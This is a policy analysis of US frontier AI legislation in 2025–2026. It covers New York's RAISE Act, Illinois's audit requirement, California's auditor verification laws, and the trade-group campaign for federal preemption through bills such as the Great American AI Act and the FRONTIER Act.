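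The amendments to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the whole article. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The new office is one of the main differences because it can write its own rules.

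The trade groups failed to get a veto, but the final law was much closer to the California law that developers already had to follow. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, welcomed the alignment with California on the day Hochul signed the act. CCIA (2026) was less content, telling legislators in January that the act set New York on "a concerning path" and asking them to keep improving it.

### Illinois requires audits

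SIIA and BSA gave their views in Illinois before the audit bill was public. In April 2026 SIIA testified against state rules for frontier models and called audits premature. At a Senate hearing on 9 April, BSA's Pensyl argued that frontier-model safety involves national security and belongs in a single national law. She objected to audits in a passage about high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, so she was not responding to what Illinois later proposed.

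State Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced that proposal, SB 315, on 13 May. It largely followed the California and New York laws but added yearly audits for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that the audits became the main point of dispute in committee. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to specify who may conduct audits, what an audit must include and how to protect confidential information, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic, the Secure AI Project (a safety group) and Senate Republicans contributed to the amendments.

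TechNet still objected. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on 20 May that Illinois would be asking private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certifications. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an expensive requirement for firms with few or no lawyers. Firms above the $500 million revenue threshold have lawyers, but Kudon also argued that many more AI companies would pass it as the industry grew, which is a reason to revise the threshold in a few years.

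OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 and testified for it. OpenAI presented the bill as a step towards a national standard that focuses on the most capable models and leaves smaller companies alone. Both companies belong to TechNet, and OpenAI also belongs to BSA, so the trade groups disagreed with two of the few members the bill would directly bind.

### Can anyone do the audits?

Writing for NetChoice on 2 June, Bos (2026) asked Governor JB Pritzker in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* to veto the bill, or at least to strike the audit section. CCIA made its own request three days later in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). Both groups argued that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for such audits, and that nobody certifies, licenses or oversees the auditors. These passages are worded almost identically,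 so the letters probably share a draft and shouldn't count as two separate assessments of the market.

Their factual claim is largely right. There is no licence for auditors of frontier models and no settled standard for auditing them. But Bos was wrong to write that the bill had no standards for what audits should assess. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists what an Illinois audit report must contain. The auditor has to state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

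Auditing a company's compliance is much more ordinary work than certifying that its model is safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. A compliance audit checks whether the developer published a framework, ran the tests it promised and reported the incidents it found. An auditor with access to the records and some technical help can answer most of this. Some judgement is still needed. In testimony to the Illinois House, NetChoice (2026) said auditors could not measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight". That is a fair example, but accountants make judgements about vague terms too.

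CCIA proposed that Illinois study the question first, as Virginia was doing. Virginia's study covers whether independent organisations could assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage, whether objective measures exist, and whether the state could license the assessors. These are the right questions to ask before certifying that models are safe, but they matter less when checking whether a company has kept its published promises.

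Supporters could also argue that firms have time to prepare, since the audits start on 1 January 2028, almost eighteen months after the bill became law, and that a legal requirement gives them a reason to build the expertise that the trade groups found missing. Bos had already objected that the bill sets out no path for developing standards, and the first audits may not be thorough. But she also claimed that "no regulated entity can realistically meet" the requirement, although two regulated entities had testified in favour of it. The California committee recounts that in 2024 Anthropic wanted to develop third-party testing gradually, through trial and error, whereas by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for the most powerful models.

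The more worrying weakness is that a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (Akerman). Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of its other provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini). They include a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and a requirement that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)).

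### California's verification laws

If nobody certifies AI auditors, a state can start doing so itself. California took this route with two bills that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The companion bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive).

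The trade groups mostly opposed this as well. In July TechNet opposed SB 813, partly because it would add to the patchwork, and CalChamber opposed it unless amended. CalChamber doubted that the seven-member commission then in the bill could set standards for fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity. BSA complained that the two bills "put the cart before the horse" by creating a California regime before international standards were ready. In an August letter, BSA added that legislators should first establish whether and where independent verification is needed. SIIA is not listed among the supporters or opponents in the committee's July analysis of SB 813.

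BSA opposed audits because no one vets the auditors, then opposed a system for vetting them. The two positions are in some tension, but they are compatible because BSA wanted the vetting to rest on standards from national and international bodies. Those bodies may take years to produce standards, and accepting BSA's argument would mean having no audit requirement until they do.

The final law conceded a lot to its opponents. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates no commission and requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable. It also states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the framework voluntary. California has therefore not restored the audits it dropped from SB 53.

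The law lets a verification organisation charge the company it assesses a market rate, but prohibits payment that depends on the result. The agency has until 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, to publish its criteria. According to CalMatters' summary of AB 1405, the registry follows by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell the audits it covers. Developers may therefore have to choose auditors for the first Illinois audits before California has designated or registered any.

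## The campaign for a federal law that overrides state laws

When trade groups asked governors to veto frontier-model bills, they usually added that Congress, not the states, should legislate on the subject. SIIA took this view before any state had a frontier-model law. In October 2024, shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SIIA (2024) urged Congress to pass two bills that would authorise a federal body to lead on AI safety and security, with a focus on frontier models, but Congress passed neither.

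The groups agree that a federal law should override some state laws, but they disagree about which ones, for how long, and whether Congress must impose duties of its own at the same time.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into a large budget bill in 2025. It came with almost no federal duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. In June the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it so that states had to comply if they wanted certain federal broadband money (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*).

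The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) backed the moratorium in a letter of 9 June, along with many state and local chambers and a few national associations, such as the Meat Institute. SIIA, BSA, TechNet, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress did not sign. The signers wanted to give Congress time to write its own rules "as necessary", so Congress could have overridden the states and passed no rules of its own for a decade.

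The trade groups pointed out that state and local legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but most bills never become law, so the count is a poor measure of the burden on companies. The groups also argued that people in states with no AI rules would suffer, because companies would build one national product that complied with other states' rules. But a company that can build one product for the whole country isn't dealing with fifty incompatible regimes. The argument does still support a democratic objection, since people in Texas may have to live with rules made by California legislators whom they can't vote out.

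In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

### SIIA's proposal

Three months later SIIA proposed a different bargain, in which Congress would impose disclosure, testing and governance duties on frontier developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute within NIST, would have the central role. In return, the law would expressly override state rules on how companies develop models. States would keep their general consumer-protection and civil-rights laws, and some rules on how people use AI.

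SIIA accepts some state AI laws. It praised California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law signed in October 2025. The law requires companies to make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a user could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. SIIA's praise counts against the suspicion that it brings up everyday harms only to avoid rules on frontier models.

SB 243 also fits SIIA's division between development and use, because it regulates a product that companies offer to the public. But the Future of Privacy Forum, writing about chatbot laws in general, observes that a law starts to look like a rule on development if companies can comply only by changing how a model is trained. A badly drafted federal law could therefore put the kind of state law that SIIA likes at risk.

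SIIA gave three main reasons for a federal law: AI development is interstate commerce, the federal government has the expertise on national security, and developers shouldn't have to make duplicate reports to different states.

The White House also made the first argument in its March 2026 legislative framework, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). A company usually sells the same model in every state, which is a good reason to think Congress may legislate. But states regulate many goods that cross their borders, and they don't normally wait for Congress to act first.

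The argument about expertise is much stronger. Someone has to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and state agencies have few people who can. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI opposes broad preemption, but his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) argues that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more capacity for complex regulation than any state, and that it should start building expertise now because it can't do so in a hurry. However, Congress could use that expertise by adding federal duties on top of the state ones. SIIA has also acknowledged that the expertise needs money. Its *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a statement supporting a new version of one of the 2024 bills, called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop AI guidance but short of resources.

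### How different are the state laws?

When SIIA complained about duplicate reports, California had the only frontier AI law, but there are now three. The table is based on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, and the audit date comes from the Illinois law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that defines a frontier model | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
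| Published safety framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Regular filings on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the three laws "substantially identical". The remaining differences don't force a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. A company can report incidents within 72 hours everywhere (or 24 hours, as California requires, if lives are in imminent danger), file its ownership details and hire the auditor that Illinois requires. It must still send similar reports to different state offices, whose staff may interpret "incident" slightly differently. For a company with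 more than $500 million in revenue, this is a nuisance and a small expense.

The patchwork argument is more reasonable as a forecast. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also covers bills in Massachusetts and Michigan, of which only Michigan's would require outside audits. New York's new AI office can write its own rules, and legislators in other states may want different ones. So far, though, legislators have tended to copy other states, as New York and Illinois did.

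The argument is also stronger for other kinds of AI law, such as rules on hiring tools, where state approaches vary more. Those rules matter far more to most of SIIA's members than frontier laws that don't apply to them. But SIIA's proposal would leave some regulation of AI's uses to the states, so it would remove the small differences between frontier laws and leave many members with much of the patchwork that affects them.

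### How much to override

After the Senate vote, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill in November 2025, and President Trump publicly supported the idea (Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). That attempt failed too. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the trade groups still needed Congress to override them.

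In January 2026 BSA proposed that when Congress creates a national approach to a specific AI issue, that approach should override state laws on that issue only. BSA's *Preemption With Precision* uses frontier safety as its example and suggests "clear, mandatory obligations" to write a safety framework and disclose information about it, broadly as California and New York require. This is narrower than SIIA's proposal. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic risk that didn't address training data, state laws on training data would remain in force under BSA's principle, but SIIA's proposal could override them as rules on model development.

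In a coalition letter of 28 January, more than 40 organisations asked Congress to override "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a national framework (Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026)). Most were conservative or free-market advocacy groups. The signers included CCIA, NetChoice, CTA and R Street, but not SIIA, BSA, TechNet, Chamber of Progress or the U.S. Chamber.

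A missing signature doesn't prove disagreement, since a group may dislike the wording or the other signatories. But the positions of SIIA and BSA clearly differed from the letter's in substance. Both groups had proposed replacing state rules with federal duties, while the letter's proposal was to remove the state rules before the federal duties were in place.

In its June 2026 statement on a federal draft, TechNet called for "clear national rules" that avoid a patchwork, but did not say how much state law they should replace. Chamber of Progress did not sign the June 2025 or January 2026 letter.

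| Group | What Congress should override | For how long | Federal duties in exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber, June 2025 | State and local rules specific to AI | Ten years | No, only later if necessary |
| SIIA, October 2025 | State rules on model development | Tied to the new federal law | Yes |
| BSA, January 2026 | State laws on the issue Congress has dealt with | Tied to the new federal law | Yes |
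| CCIA and NetChoice, January 2026 | "Certain" AI-specific state laws | Temporarily, with no number of years | Not at first |
| TechNet, June 2026 | Conflicting state rules | Not specified | Yes, in general terms |

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing a bill (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had helped persuade her to support it.

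The draft resembled SIIA's proposal in structure. Frontier developers would publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and would report critical incidents to CAISI. For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still enforce general laws and laws on what happens after a model is deployed.

The draft also required outside audits, which the trade groups had been resisting. Within a year of the law's enactment, and every six months after that, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. This requirement is stricter than the Illinois law.

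TechNet and BSA nevertheless welcomed the draft. Federal licensing would have supplied the national standards that TechNet had found missing in Illinois, so TechNet could support the draft without contradicting itself. BSA (2026) called the draft "credible and substantive" and wanted to comment further on definitions, thresholds, audits and reporting. Its statement didn't mention preemption, though the draft's preemption went well beyond the "precise" version BSA had recommended in January.

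The draft's reach depends on how a court would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. Bullock thinks a court would probably look at what a state law does in practice, and he cites a Supreme Court case about slaughterhouses as precedent. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the *sale* of meat from animals handled in certain ways. The Court struck down the ban because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operate. By the same reasoning, a state couldn't avoid preemption under the draft by presenting a rule on training as a rule on sales.

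Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have overridden several laws that have little to do with catastrophes, including a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft might also have overridden laws protecting children from chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

### What opponents fear

On 16 June, lawmakers from more than 40 states asked Congress to reject the three-year preemption, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, who had sponsored their states' frontier AI laws. The lawmakers objected that the draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections".

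That is true of state rules on training data, discrimination and chatbots, many of which the draft would have cancelled without replacing them. It isn't true of frontier safety, where the federal duties were at least as demanding as the state ones in most respects. The lawmakers also expected technology companies to use the clause in court against laws it wasn't meant to cover, which was a reasonable fear given how unclear the wording was.

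Two days later, more than 130 unions, consumer groups and other organisations wrote that Congress would be freezing state action "over the fear of a patchwork that has not materialized" (Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026)). They argued that states had deliberately kept their few regulatory laws consistent with one another, which was largely true of the laws on frontier AI models.

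They also described the states as the only enforcers protecting the public from AI harms. The frontier laws are weak evidence for that so far. In June, only California's was in effect. Bullock notes that xAI complies with it by publishing a minimal framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Preemption would have removed California's modest safeguard and two others that had not yet taken effect.

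The loss of future laws would have mattered more. In a Roll Call story carried by ArcaMax, Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling". Bullock argues that states would have lost the chance to pass laws on model development in 2027, 2028 and 2029. Three years is a very long time for this technology, since Mythos alone changed the White House's attitude within a few months. The federal rules that come with a preemption clause could easily be out of date well before the clause is supposed to expire.

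The industry responds that preemption, in the words of the January letter, "is not about leaving AI unregulated". The letter's signers argued that existing laws and federal agencies would still apply, and that a time limit would keep Congress from settling the matter permanently before anyone understood the technology. They also argued that small companies can't afford to follow many different state laws.

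These arguments are decent for AI in general but weaker for frontier models. Fraud and negligence laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and they don't require a developer to publish its safety plans or report a near miss. Small companies have few or no duties under the frontier laws. Safety groups and unions aren't the only ones who see value in such laws. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), its study of the three state laws.

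A better reply for SIIA is that its proposal would create federal duties in the same law that overrides the state ones, so passing it would leave no gap in the rules on frontier safety. But SIIA opposed frontier rules in California, New York and Illinois when there were no federal ones, and Congress has still not passed a frontier law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer and that none had reached the floor by mid-September 2026. If New York and Illinois had taken SIIA's advice, California's would be the only frontier law in the country.

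State laws don't seem to have hindered Congress. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. A company that already obeys three similar state laws also has more reason to want a federal law than a company with no duties.

### From the FRONTIER Act to December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan responded to the criticism by introducing a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). It would override state laws only on the catastrophic-risk issues it covered, leaving states their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. This was very close to BSA's principle.

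The change won over some opponents. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but now supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it "meaningfully better", and Bullock thought it by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere. Both still wanted changes, as did AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, which asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready (*What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office). AVERI's request is sensible because a new agency may need a year or more to write rules and license auditors, and if preemption were immediate, nobody would be enforcing anything on those subjects until it finished.

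Many safety advocates do not object to federal preemption itself. They are willing to give up state frontier laws for federal ones that are at least as strong, so the trade groups that want a single standard could have had one on those terms. TechNet responded to the new bill by agreeing that the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. It called the June draft, which has broader preemption, "a constructive starting point".

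The July bill went to committee and was still there in September. In October some Democrats worried that Republicans would push through an AI bill of their own after the election, before the new Congress took office (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Democrats won both houses in that election.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI proposals in Congress by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

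| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representative Don Beyer | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and models must meet federal safety standards |

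None of them would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have created a single national standard on catastrophic risk, but the new version would not, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

These bills contain half of what SIIA proposed in October 2025. They would give frontier developers federal duties, in some cases much heavier than SIIA intended, but developers would still have to obey stricter state laws. The trade groups could try to restore preemption when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump is an ally, and any bill would need his signature or a vote by Congress to override his veto. But the groups would also have to persuade a Democratic Congress, eighteen months after all but one senator voted to remove the moratorium.
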